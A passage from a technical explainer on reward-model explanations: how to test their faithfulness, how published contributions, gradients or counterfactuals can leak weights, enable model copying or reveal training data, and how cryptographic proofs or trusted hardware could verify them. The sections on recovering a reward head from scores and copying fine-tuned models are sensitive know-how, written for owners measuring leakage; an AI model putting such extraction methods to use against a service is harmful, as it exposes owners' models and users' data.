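The explainer draws random sets of parts that were not among the sets used to compute the explanation. It removes each set, queries the model on what remains, and compares the score with the sum of the contributions. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 random masks for each input, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000. R² summarises the result, but the typical error in points is easier to compare with the contributions. In the ethanol example, the root-mean-square error is 0.94 points, so the explanation is too imprecise to support a claim about the disclaimer's contribution of −0.5.

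Random masks remove about half of the parts, but readers mostly ask about removing one or two, so the explainer should report small removals separately. For removals from the full ethanol response, the Shapley values are off by 1 point for the answer, 0.5 for the disclaimer and 1.5 for the citation.

A low or negative R² is a clear failure. If more queries don't improve it even for a fitted additive model, interactions are probably the cause, and the explainer should add the largest ones and repeat the test. If R² stays low, it is better to publish the measured effect of removing each part from the full response and say that these effects don't add up to the total.

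#### Deletion against random deletion

If the ranking is right, removing the highest-ranked parts should lower the score more than removing other parts. To test this, the explainer deletes, say, the top three parts, then many random sets of three with about the same total length, because a reward model may react to length. The ranking fails if the drop for the top three is within the usual range for the random sets. With 99 random sets, the top three would cause the largest drop by chance about once in a hundred times. Removing parts with negative contributions should raise the score, so they need the opposite test.

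Kang and colleagues divide the change in output by the original output. This ratio makes no sense for a reward model, because adding a constant to every score would change it. The explainer should report the drop in score either in points or as a share of the gap between the scores of the full and empty responses.

You et al. point out that deletion scores favour models that use few features, however faithful the explanation is. An explainer should therefore compare the top-ranked parts with random parts of the same model, not deletion scores between models. If the ranking fails this test, the explainer should withdraw it and publish the measured drops for individual parts next to the range for random ones.

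#### Stability across seeds and baselines

An additive explanation fails if repeating the calculation with new random seeds changes the sign of a contribution or the order of the top-ranked parts. Running more queries usually fixes this. If the explainer can't run enough, the explanation should not include a sign or rank for the affected parts.

More queries do not help when the contributions depend on the baseline, so the explainer should repeat the calculation with at least two ways of removing a part, such as deletion and resampling. In the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with the minimum value of every feature, and they saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and model. If a sentence contributes +1 under deletion and −0.5 under resampling, the average of +0.25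 measures neither the effect of leaving the sentence out nor the effect of replacing it with what the policy would usually write. The explainer should report both numbers and state which effect each one measures.

#### Agreement between methods

With query access, the explainer can also compare Shapley values, LIME and the measured effect of removing each part. If these disagree about the sign of a contribution or about which part is most important, interactions may be large or the methods may measure different things. The explainer should then choose the method that fits the reader's question and report the conflicting results as well.

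Agreement between additive methods is much weaker evidence. For the ethanol response, a linear regression that weights all eight subsets equally gives contributions of 3, −0.5 and 1.5, the same as the Shapley values. Both methods are additive, so both miss the interactions, and their agreement doesn't show that the citation alone is worth 1.5 points. An explanation that agrees with another method's but fails to predict the effects of new perturbations should count as a failure.

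## What a published explanation reveals about the weights

An explanation that passes these tests predicts how the model will score new text, and an outsider can use the same information to imitate the model. Publishing it can cost the owner three things:

- Exact parameters: the outsider calculates some or all of the secret weights.
- A working copy: the outsider builds another model that gives nearly the same outputs, usually with different weights.
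- Facts about the training data: the outsider learns, for example, whether the owner trained on a particular conversation.

Each loss can occur without the others. A copy may agree with the original on 95% of inputs and share none of its weights. Someone who knows a few thousand weights out of 8 billion still can't run the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the holder of a copy can analyse it offline and fine-tune it for harmful purposes, beyond the original service's access controls and usage limits. Anyone with a copy of a reward model could search for text that it scores higher than it should.

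### Exact weights from linear models and small networks

One explanation is enough to recover the credit scorecard's weight for missed payments. They contributed −12 points for an applicant whose missed payments were 1.5 above the mean, so the weight is −12 / 1.5 = −8.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a single gradient reveals the whole model except for any constant term. Publishing gradient × input instead hides nothing from the person who submitted the input, because they can divide by it to recover the gradient. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) treat the two as equivalent for this reason in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*.

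Milli and colleagues' main theorem concerns a network with one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = sum over i from 1 to h of wᵢ × max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Here x is a list of d numbers, Aᵢ is the list of weights into hidden unit i, and wᵢ is the weight on that unit's output. This is a two-layer ReLU network, in which each hidden unit applies the function max(z, 0). A unit adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient when Aᵢ · x is positive and nothing when it is negative. If two nearby inputs differ only in whether one unit is on, their gradients differ by exactly wᵢAᵢ, up to sign, which is that unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight.

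Milli and colleagues prove that O(h log h) queries, each returning a gradient and an output, are enough to recover the function with high probability. This bound does not depend on the input's dimension. The recovered network gives the same output as the original on every input, but its weights may differ, because doubling Aᵢ and halving wᵢ leaves the output unchanged.

A counting argument shows that this is close to the minimum. The network has dh + h parameters, and each query returns d + 1 numbers. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is 78,500 parameters and 785 numbers per query, so an outsider needs at least about 100 queries. If the service returned only the output, each query would give one number, and the outsider would need at least about 78,000 queries.

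The theorem assumes that the lists Aᵢ are linearly independent, which requires h to be no larger than d. Milli and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to a network with one more layer, so it doesn't apply to a transformer with dozens of layers. A published explanation of text also usually contains much less than the gradient. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the gradient for a 500-token response has about 2 million numbers, but only 500 are left once the explainer adds up the results for each token.

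### The head of a reward model

A reward model's score is w_r · h + b, where h is now the list of numbers at the last token. Suppose the owner took a public language model of width 4,096, froze its layers, and trained only the head. Anyone can compute h for any text, so each published score gives a linear equation with 4,097 unknowns: the 4,096 weights and b. About 4,097 scores determine the head exactly if the texts differ enough for the equations to be independent. Since everything else is public, anyone who solves the equations has the entire reward model.

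Contributions also provide equations for the weights. An exact Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between scores, so b cancels and the value equals w_r multiplied by the same weighted sum of differences between the lists h. An outsider who knows the parts and the baseline can compute those lists. Explanations of 410 responses with ten parts each would provide enough equations for the 4,096 weights. For a single response with 12 parts, the full table of subset scores has 4,096 entries, one fewer than needed for the weights and b. But the subsets of one response are similar texts, so small rounding errors in their scores could cause large errors in the recovered weights.

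Some developers do work with frozen language models. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) changes only the prompt, the layer that supplies the activations, and the head. ArmoRM's designers likewise trained their head on frozen layers. If an owner used that design with a public backbone and a secret head, each response published with its raw ratings would give one equation for each of the 19 ratings. With about 4,097 such responses, anyone could solve for all 19 lists of weights.

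Fine-tuning the backbone removes this shortcut, because an outsider can no longer compute h. A sparse autoencoder can still expose the head. Each feature's reward weight is w_r · dᵢ, so publishing the direction dᵢ with that weight gives outsiders another linear equation for w_r. A dictionary of 32,000 features will normally contain 4,096 independent directions, which is enough to determine the head. Publishing only the features' names and weights does not provide these equations.

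SARM's head consists of the feature weights. If the owner publishes a feature's contribution and its activation, anyone can divide the contribution by the activation to get the weight. No response activates more than 192 of the 65,536 features, so recovering all the weights this way would take at least 342 responses.

Revealing the head matters much less when the backbone is secret. The outsider learns only several thousand of the model's billions of weights and can't use them to score new text. The outsider can also see from the head which features raise the score, but the owner meant to explain that anyway.

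Some of a model's weights can be extracted even if its developer publishes no explanations. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), Carlini and colleagues partially extracted commercial language models using only queries.

### What a parameter count leaves out

An explanation of a 500-token response contains 500 numbers. Even if every number determined one parameter, an outsider would need 16 million such explanations to determine 8 billion parameters. Exact recovery of a large fine-tuned model from token contributions is therefore very unlikely, but an outsider might still be able to build a working copy.

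Someone who wants to copy a fine-tuned model can start from a public language model, quite possibly the same one its owner started from. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) tested this on services built by fine-tuning BERT, a public language model with over 100 million parameters. The copier sent texts to the service and fine-tuned the public BERT on its answers. Most of the experiments used as many queries as there were examples in the service's original training set, and the copies were highly accurate.

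Fine-tuning adds far less information than a parameter count suggests. SARM's final training stage used 80,000 preference pairs. Each choice between two responses is one bit, so the annotators' choices amount to 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. A score carries more information than a choice because it shows by how much one response beats another. A few hundred thousand scores could therefore plausibly be enough to copy such a model closely, although the BERT experiments involved other tasks.

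The owner also needs to know how much the explanation reveals beyond what the scores already do. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) call this marginal leakage in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It is an attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it, given the same number of queries and the same background knowledge.

Anyone who can query the model can run Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP or LIME and produce the same explanation. Publishing it saves them queries but reveals nothing they couldn't have found out themselves. Explanations based on gradients, activations or autoencoder features can reveal more.

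### Whether explanations make copying easier

Oksuz and colleagues designed Autolycus, an attack that copies a classifier using LIME or SHAP explanations. It worked well with few queries, but the results did not show how much the explanations contributed. To find out, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later examined the attack's components separately in *CUTPURSE*. They tested 30 combinations of six tabular datasets and five kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression and random forests. They measured success by fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the copy and the original make the same prediction.

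Autolycus uses the explanation's ranking to decide which features to change in its next query. When Magara and colleagues chose the features at random, fidelity hardly changed. Compared with random choice, the SHAP ranking lowered fidelity by 0.16 percentage points on average (95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35), and the LIME ranking lowered it by 0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18). The effect was much larger for some models. The SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree that classified mushrooms and lowered it by 11.2 points for a logistic regression on the same data.

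For tabular data, LIME divides each continuous feature into four ranges and reports the edges of the range that contains the input. Using these edges to choose new feature values raised fidelity, the copy's rate of agreement with the original model, by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. The largest gain was for a logistic regression that distinguished 17 crops. A copy made with the full explanation agreed with the original on 80.4% of inputs, compared with 39.5% when the service withheld the edges.

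But the edges reveal nothing about the model. By default, LIME puts them at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its background data, and an outsider with similar data can calculate nearly the same ones. In the 12 combinations where edges clearly helped, the service's edges were on average 0.7 points worse than the outsider's. For the crop model, an outsider needed only one example of each crop to match the service's edges. The service's edges had a clear advantage only when the outsider had no examples of most classes. They added 5.4 points when the outsider had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 handwritten digits.

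Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that never requests an explanation. It reached a mean fidelity of 80.1%, compared with 76.3% for Autolycus with full explanations. Withholding explanations would therefore have given these services little protection.

This evidence covers only tabular classifiers, with default settings for LIME and SHAP. The outsider also received class probabilities, had some realistic inputs, and knew what kind of model to train. The bin edges were the most useful part of these explanations, but LIME wouldn't produce them for a reward model, because it represents each word in a text as either present or absent. The experiment also tested only one use of the rankings, and an outsider could instead train a copy to reproduce the contributions as well as the predictions.

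Results collected by Oksuz and colleagues show that this and other uses can help:

| Explanation | Model copied | Effect on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Classifier of handwritten digits | 95% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 1,000 using labels |
| Gradients | Classifier of small photographs | 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million |
| Feature-importance scores that the copy learns to reproduce | Classifier of handwritten digits | Accuracy 1.25 points higher |
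| Feature-importance scores that the copy learns to reproduce | Classifier of small photographs | Accuracy 9.25 points higher |
| Counterfactuals | Classifier of personal incomes | About 93% agreement after 1,000 queries |

These figures don't contradict CUTPURSE, because an explanation's value to a copier depends on what it contains. A gradient gives the model's response to every input number, while a ranking gives only an order. Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. They also found little mature research on attacks against explanations of text or language models, so an owner can't infer the risk for a reward model from any of these results.

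### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual can reveal an exact threshold. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that they would have been approved with 1 missed payment instead of 2, the applicant learns that the model's limit for someone with the same income is 1 missed payment.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proves that an outsider can use counterfactual explanations to copy a decision tree, or a model that combines many trees, so that the copy makes the same prediction as the original on every possible input. The worst-case number of queries depends on how many regions the model's thresholds divide the inputs into. Four thresholds for income and three for missed payments create 5 × 4 = 20 regions, and 39 counterfactual queries are always enough. Ten features with three thresholds each create about a million regions, and the worst case is about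 2.1 million queries.

The proof assumes that the service always returns the closest counterfactual and that the outsider can restrict the search to any range of inputs. Magara and colleagues object that deployed services rarely offer this. Even without it, counterfactuals can help an outsider copy the model. In a study that Oksuz and colleagues review, copying with counterfactuals could beat a prediction-only method that had eight times as many labels.

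The contrastive explanations of Jiang and colleagues are counterfactuals for reward models, but they probably reveal much less than counterfactuals for simpler models can. GPT-4o's rewrites are not the closest texts that would reverse a preference, and a transformer has no short list of thresholds to recover. If an interface returns scores, outsiders can already see how far one response is ahead of another. Each published rewrite then gives them one more scored response, for a total of 30 if the owner publishes all the rewrites for a comparison.

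### Facts about the training data

An explanation can help an outsider find out whether the owner trained the model on a particular record, which researchers call membership inference. For a reward model, the record could be a user's private conversation.

Shokri and colleagues tested whether gradients and related explanations of tabular and image classifiers reveal if an input was in the training data. Training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training examples. Explanations tend to vary more from feature to feature for inputs near the boundary, so low variation suggests that the model trained on the input. This signal was absent when the inputs had few features, strongest at intermediate numbers, and weaker when there were so many that the model failed to learn.

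SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, leaked less. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural inputs it uses, which can also make the explanation less faithful.

Explanations that list influential training examples leak the most, because they disclose records directly. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire dataset from such explanations when the data had many features. They also found that records from minorities were at high risk, because unusual examples tend to have a large influence. If an owner explains a policy's behaviour by publishing the comparisons behind it, repeated requests may therefore expose many more comparisons.

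More recent estimates of leakage are hard to interpret. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and measured how many training images an attack could identify while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. A conventional version of the attack identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of training images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The rates were much higher when the attack was trained with non-training images from a different distribution, but such an attack may partly learn to distinguish the two kinds of image rather than detect which ones the model trained on. The attacker also starts with some of the target model's training data.

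An explanation can also leak the input it explains. Someone who knows that the weight for missed payments is −8 and the mean is 0.5 can calculate from a contribution of −12 that the applicant missed 2 payments. Oksuz and colleagues point out that protecting the training data doesn't prevent this, because the applicant's record might not have been in it. Explanations of text usually include the response alongside its contributions, so an owner who publishes them should have permission to publish the conversation.

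### Safeguards and what they cost

No safeguard protects against all three losses, and most of them make the explanation less useful:

| Safeguard | Exact weights | Working copy | Training data | Harm to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks without values | Removes the equations, though many rankings still narrow down the weights | Little protection if scores remain available | Hides the variance of the values | No signs, sizes or total |
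| Rounding | Makes recovery less precise | Probably little protection | No guarantee | None, if the rounding stays within the margin of error |
| Query limits | Can keep one user below the number of equations needed | Slows copying, unless the copier uses several accounts | Limits how many records one user can test | Outsiders may be unable to compute or check explanations |
| Differentially private training | No guarantee | Some reduction, but no guarantee | A formal limit on what any one record reveals | The model becomes less accurate |
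| Differentially private counterfactuals | No guarantee | Some reduction | Protects the generator's training records | Counterfactuals may stop working |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Makes recovery less precise | Depends on the attack | Reduced measured leakage by 46.5% to 95% | Uncertain effect on faithfulness |

#### Ranks and rounding

A ranking of 12 parts carries at most 29 bits, less than a single 32-bit number. In the ethanol example, the ranking "answer, citation, disclaimer" would hide that the disclaimer lowered the reward, and the reader could not predict what happens when a part is missing. Adding a plus or minus sign to each of the three parts solves the first problem with only three more bits. But reward models learn from rankings of whole responses, so a large number of those rankings could be enough to train a copy.

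Rounding protects the weights less than it seems to. If the lender rounds contributions to the nearest 5 points, the applicant with 2 missed payments sees −10 instead of −12, so the weight could be anywhere between −8.3 and −5. For an applicant with 8 missed payments, a contribution of −60 narrows the range to between −8.3 and −7.7. Combining more explanations narrows it further. Owners should still round sampled Shapley values to their margin of error.

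Small changes to an explanation may not stop someone from copying the model. In one study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, perturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of copied image classifiers by at most 0.65 points.

#### Query limits

A limit of 1,000 queries per user would keep one person well below the 4,097 scores needed to recover a linear head. It would also prevent an honest auditor from computing exact Shapley values for a response with 12 parts, or sampling them accurately for a much longer one. Small models may need a much stricter limit. In examples from Magara and colleagues, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than Autolycus with 100 queries but better with 250. The owner could give identified auditors a higher limit, but copiers can spread their queries over several accounts.

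An owner who publishes a fixed set of explanations, without offering a query interface, can instead limit how many numbers they reveal in total. Revealing fewer than 4,096 independent numbers prevents anyone from solving for the head exactly, but an approximate solution may already predict most scores well. Fine-tuning the backbone and keeping it secret is a stronger protection.

#### Differential privacy and noise

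Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. If the owner trains the model this way, explanations computed only from the model have the same guarantee. The guarantee covers only training records, so an outsider can still copy the model. It also doesn't cover private data that the explainer uses separately, such as background examples for LIME.

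Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, used two datasets to measure the effects of adding noise during training. One of their classifiers predicts from brain recordings whether a person's eyes are open. With the most noise, its accuracy fell from 94% to 85%, and its recall, the share of positive cases it detected, from 90% to 66%.

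They also tried adding the noise to the network that generates counterfactuals, using a classifier that predicts whether houses in an area cost more than the median. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 72% of inputs, compared with 80% without noise. But with the most noise, the counterfactuals raised the probability of the desired class by only 0.055 on average, compared with 0.488 without noise. That is a large loss of effectiveness for an 8-point reduction in agreement, especially since guessing would achieve about 50%.

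Ben Hmida and colleagues report a better trade-off for membership leakage. They limited extreme contributions, set weak ones to zero and added noise, or adjusted the explanation method's settings where it had any. This reduced measured leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness below 3.3%. However, they offer no formal guarantee, and they measure usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that gave every input the same contributions would be perfectly stable but contain no information about the model. An owner who uses these safeguards should therefore repeat the faithfulness tests on the altered explanation.

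#### Measuring the leak before publication

The owner can estimate marginal leakage by training two copies from the same public model, one on scores alone and the other on the same scores plus the planned explanations. Both copies should receive the same number of queries, and the owner should repeat the comparison for several query budgets, because explanations may help most when queries are scarce. The explanations should include any rounding or noise that the owner plans to apply before publishing them. Attaching a zero-knowledge proof would reveal nothing further about the weights, but it wouldn't reduce what the explanations themselves reveal.

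If a copy trained with the explanations and one trained without them agree with the original equally often on new responses, withholding the explanations would do little to stop anyone who can query the model from copying it. If the copy trained with explanations does clearly better, the owner can repeat the test with fewer or coarser explanations to see how much detail readers would have to give up to reduce that advantage.

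## Checking an explanation when the weights stay secret

An owner can measure what an explanation reveals before publishing it, but readers have no similar way to check that the explanation is genuine. Like the bank in the first section, a company could explain a different reward model from the one it uses. Even if it explained the right model, it could try many settings and publish the most convenient result. If the contributions show that the model rewards flattery, the company has a reason to look for settings under which they don't.

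### Why opposed parties can't rely on explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, separate two situations. Developers who debug their own model want the most accurate explanation they can get. A bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests. In that situation, Bordt and colleagues argue, explanations computed after the decision can't do their job:

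1. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method measures something different, and mathematics alone can't show which one is right.
2. The owner therefore has to choose a method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Each choice can change the explanation, and the owner can defend many of the options as reasonable.
3. An owner with something to hide can pick the combination that suits it.
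4. The reader can't prove that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

Their experiments on small tabular datasets support the first two steps. When they applied four methods to one prediction of an income classifier, SHAP gave a large contribution to the first of 12 features, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth feature highest. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. In another case, the SHAP values of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so reading an explanation may not even reveal whether the model learned anything.

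A law or contract could remove some of this freedom by fixing the method, settings and reference data in advance. But the owner would still choose the model, and equally accurate models may have different explanations.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the owner's explanation and test the model directly. This is good advice for a reward model with a public interface. Someone who suspects that it rewards flattery can compare its scores for responses with and without flattery. The advice doesn't help a person who receives one decision and can't submit further inputs. It is also less persuasive for explanations that use gradients or activations, which an examiner can't reproduce with queries.

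### Consistency checks need too many cases

People who can't query a model could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases they would need.

An explanation here consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model in that region. For example, a bank might say that it rejects everyone who earns between 28,000 and 32,000 and has missed at least two payments. The explanation's local loss is the share of cases in the region on which the rule and the model disagree. The auditor wants to know how many of the bank's explanations have a local loss above a limit γ.

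Testing the rule requires other cases from the same region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, a pool of 10,000 applicants will probably include nobody else from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of all cases in the smallest region. With fewer cases, there is always some model and set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that works with on the order of 1/λ cases, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

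For models with many features, the regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model accepts all points on the inner and outer spheres and rejects all those on the middle one. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either fails on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

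The auditor in this theory receives randomly drawn cases. An outsider who can choose their own inputs is in a much better position, because they can put all their test cases in the relevant region. For a reward model, they can run the faithfulness tests described earlier. The theory also doesn't cover Shapley values, which aren't tied to a region. Even for the explanations it does cover, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider passing the check necessary but not sufficient for trust. They conclude that checking explanations of complex models requires an auditor with more access.

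### How ExpProof works

The owner can instead prove that it computed the explanation correctly. ExpProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, does this for LIME with two cryptographic tools.

A commitment is a string that the owner computes from the weights and publishes. It reveals nothing about the weights, and the owner can't later match it to different ones. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a computation on the secret weights was correct, without revealing anything else about them. The owner can always produce a proof if the claim is true, and has only a negligible chance of producing one if it is false.

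Before any customers arrive, the owner publishes one commitment to the weights and another to a secret random number. The network's architecture is public, and the owner either publishes the LIME settings or commits to them too. Each request then goes through these steps:

1. The customer submits an input and a random number of their own.
2. The owner adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate altered copies of the input.
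3. The owner runs the model on the input and on every copy, and proves that each output came from the committed weights.
4. The owner calculates how much weight LIME gives each copy. Exponentials take a lot of work to prove, so the proof checks the values against a table.
5. The owner fits LIME's linear model to the outputs and proves that the fit is close to the best possible one.
6. The customer receives the decision, the largest coefficients and the proof, and checks the proof with a short computation.

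The shared random number prevents the owner from generating many sets of copies and keeping the one with the most convenient explanation. The owner has to commit to its half before seeing the customer's half, and the owner's half stays secret from the customer, so neither can control the sum. The customer can check how stable the explanation is by submitting the same input again with a new random number, which produces a new set of copies.

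#### Proving that the fit is right

LIME fits a linear model by minimising the sum of its squared errors and a penalty for large coefficients. Searching for that minimum inside a proof would take too long, so Yadav and colleagues use the proof to check a solution instead, which can be much easier than finding one.

Take a cost with only one coefficient w:

l(w) = ½(w − 3)² + |w|

Its minimum is 2.5, at w = 2. Problems of this kind have a companion function, the dual, whose values never exceed that minimum. Here it is

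g(v) = 3v − ½v², for v between −1 and 1

and it reaches 2.5 at v = 1. The owner supplies both w and v, and the proof checks that v is in the allowed range and that l(w) − g(v), called the duality gap, is below a small limit. Because the true minimum lies between the two values, a small gap guarantees that the cost of the owner's solution is close to the minimum.

An owner who reports w = 2 can supply v = 1 and show a gap of zero. If the owner instead reports w = 1, the cost is 3 and no permitted v makes g larger than 2.5, so the gap is at least 0.5 and the proof fails.

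A small gap bounds the objective value but doesn't bound the error in each coefficient. If two features always changed together, the owner could move credit from one to the other with little effect on the objective value. LIME's copies change the features separately, which makes this much harder.

#### The test

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and LIME used 300 altered copies of the input for each explanation. On a server with 64 processors, proving an explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 KB.

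They also tested random forests and BorderLIME, a variant that first searches for the closest point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This helps when all the copies near the original input get the same decision and LIME therefore has nothing to explain. The table gives average figures for LIME with normally distributed copies that all have equal weight:

| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
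|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

The proof system works with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%. The explanations matched the models better with 5,000 copies than with 300, but the reported proving times are for 300 copies.

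These networks have roughly 500 to 700 weights. A reward model with 8 billion parameters has over 10 million times as many.

### What 300 proved scores would cost

Extending ExpProof to a reward model would mean proving the score of every altered copy of a response. Shapley values would also require proving the scores, but instead of checking a fit, the proof would only have to confirm that the random orders came from the shared number and that the averages were correct. In both cases, proving the scores would be nearly all of the work.

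Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion. Without a fast graphics processor (GPU), proofs are still slow even for small language models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, on a text of only 16 tokens. At that speed, 300 passes would take about 44 hours.

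Newer systems are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, which proves about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a model that uses about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token. For zkLLM, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds per pass on a 7-billion-parameter model. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate for 300 passes on a single machine:

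| System | Length of each pass | Time for 300 passes | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | not given | 32 hours | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens | 7.7 hours | No |
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens | 46 minutes | Yes |

The models and hardware differ, so the table shows only the order of magnitude. An explainer could save time by spreading the passes over several machines. Solberg puts the price of one 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, or about $19 for 300 proofs. A company could afford this for a disputed case, but not for every response that its reward model scores during training. A more demanding explanation, such as exact Shapley values for a response with 12 parts, would need 4,096 scores, which would take about 10.5 hours at FlashProve's speed.

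Sable and FlashProve were built to prove which tokens a language model writes. To use them on a reward model, a developer would have to replace the final step with the reward model's scalar head. The scalar head is a small part of the computation, and the estimate assumes that this change has little effect on speed.

Leakage and proof size are obstacles as well as speed. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge and are meant for models with public weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. With 300 scores per explanation and a proof for each score, 67 explanations would produce that many proofs. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but each is about 18.8 MB, so one explanation would need 5.6 GB of proofs.

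#### Proving the model that actually runs

Both systems also produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while companies normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. In Solberg's test on ordinary text, both versions had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof concerns a substitute for the model the company serves. The owner of a reward model could avoid this problem by also using the whole-number version for its real scores. Otherwise, it should publish the scores of both versions so readers can see whether the differences are small compared with the contributions.

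Song's own system leaves the floating-point model as it is and proves a random sample of its computation. With the default settings, the proof is guaranteed to fail only if at least half of the computation is wrong. This is enough to catch a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, because that would change nearly all of the computation. It protects an explanation much less, because an owner could change the contributions by falsifying only a few of the 300 scores. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as long.

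*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also checks a random part of the computation. Its commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof discloses the weights in the part it checks, so an owner who wants to keep the weights secret can't use the method freely.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the owner followed the stated method with the committed model, but the explanation can still be poor if the method is unsuitable. For example, LIME's linear model can be the best possible fit to the 300 outputs and still predict them badly. The owner could also prove how well the explanation predicts the scores of new altered copies, but each copy would need a proof too.

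The owner also still chooses the settings. A commitment prevents the owner from changing them for a particular customer, but the owner can still try many combinations beforehand and commit to the one that makes the model look best. If the settings are published, others can repeat the calculation on similar open models and see whether the choice was unusual.

A proof also doesn't show how the owner trained the model. Yadav and colleagues warn that an owner could train a biased model whose explanations look harmless. Detecting this would take a proof of training, which requires even more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but the test used 512 tokens, and training uses far more text. A proof that the owner followed a certain training procedure also wouldn't show that the annotators' choices were sensible.

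Proving an explanation of a reward model doesn't show that the company trained its policy against that model. The bank's credit model makes the decision about the applicant, so the same proof can cover both the decision and its explanation, but a reward model affects users only through the policy trained against it. The company could commit to a harmless reward model, prove every explanation of it, and train its policy against another one. Comparing the policy's log-ratios with the committed model's scores might expose a large mismatch, but imperfect training also causes mismatches. To be sure which reward model was used, a reader needs evidence about the training run.

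### Trusted hardware and auditors

Other checks require the reader to trust someone, but they can cover more kinds of explanation:

| Check | Whom or what the reader has to trust | Explanations it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that checks it | Any computation in principle; so far, LIME on small models |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer | Any computation that the chip can run, including gradients and activations |
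| Auditor with access to the weights | The auditor | Any computation, and the training records if the owner provides them |
| Authority or court | The institution and its experts | Whatever the law allows it to demand |

Trusted hardware is a processor that runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The owner could publish the code that computes the explanation, since the code doesn't contain the weights, and load the committed weights into the protected area. The reader would check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The model can run normally, without a mathematical proof of every step, so computing thousands of scores or a decomposition into autoencoder features should be feasible.

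Song points out that this moves the reader's trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to keep secrets from someone with physical control of it. It also works only on certain GPUs, not on the chips that Google and Amazon design for AI. A company using those chips would have to compute its explanations on different hardware, where rounding may change the scores slightly.

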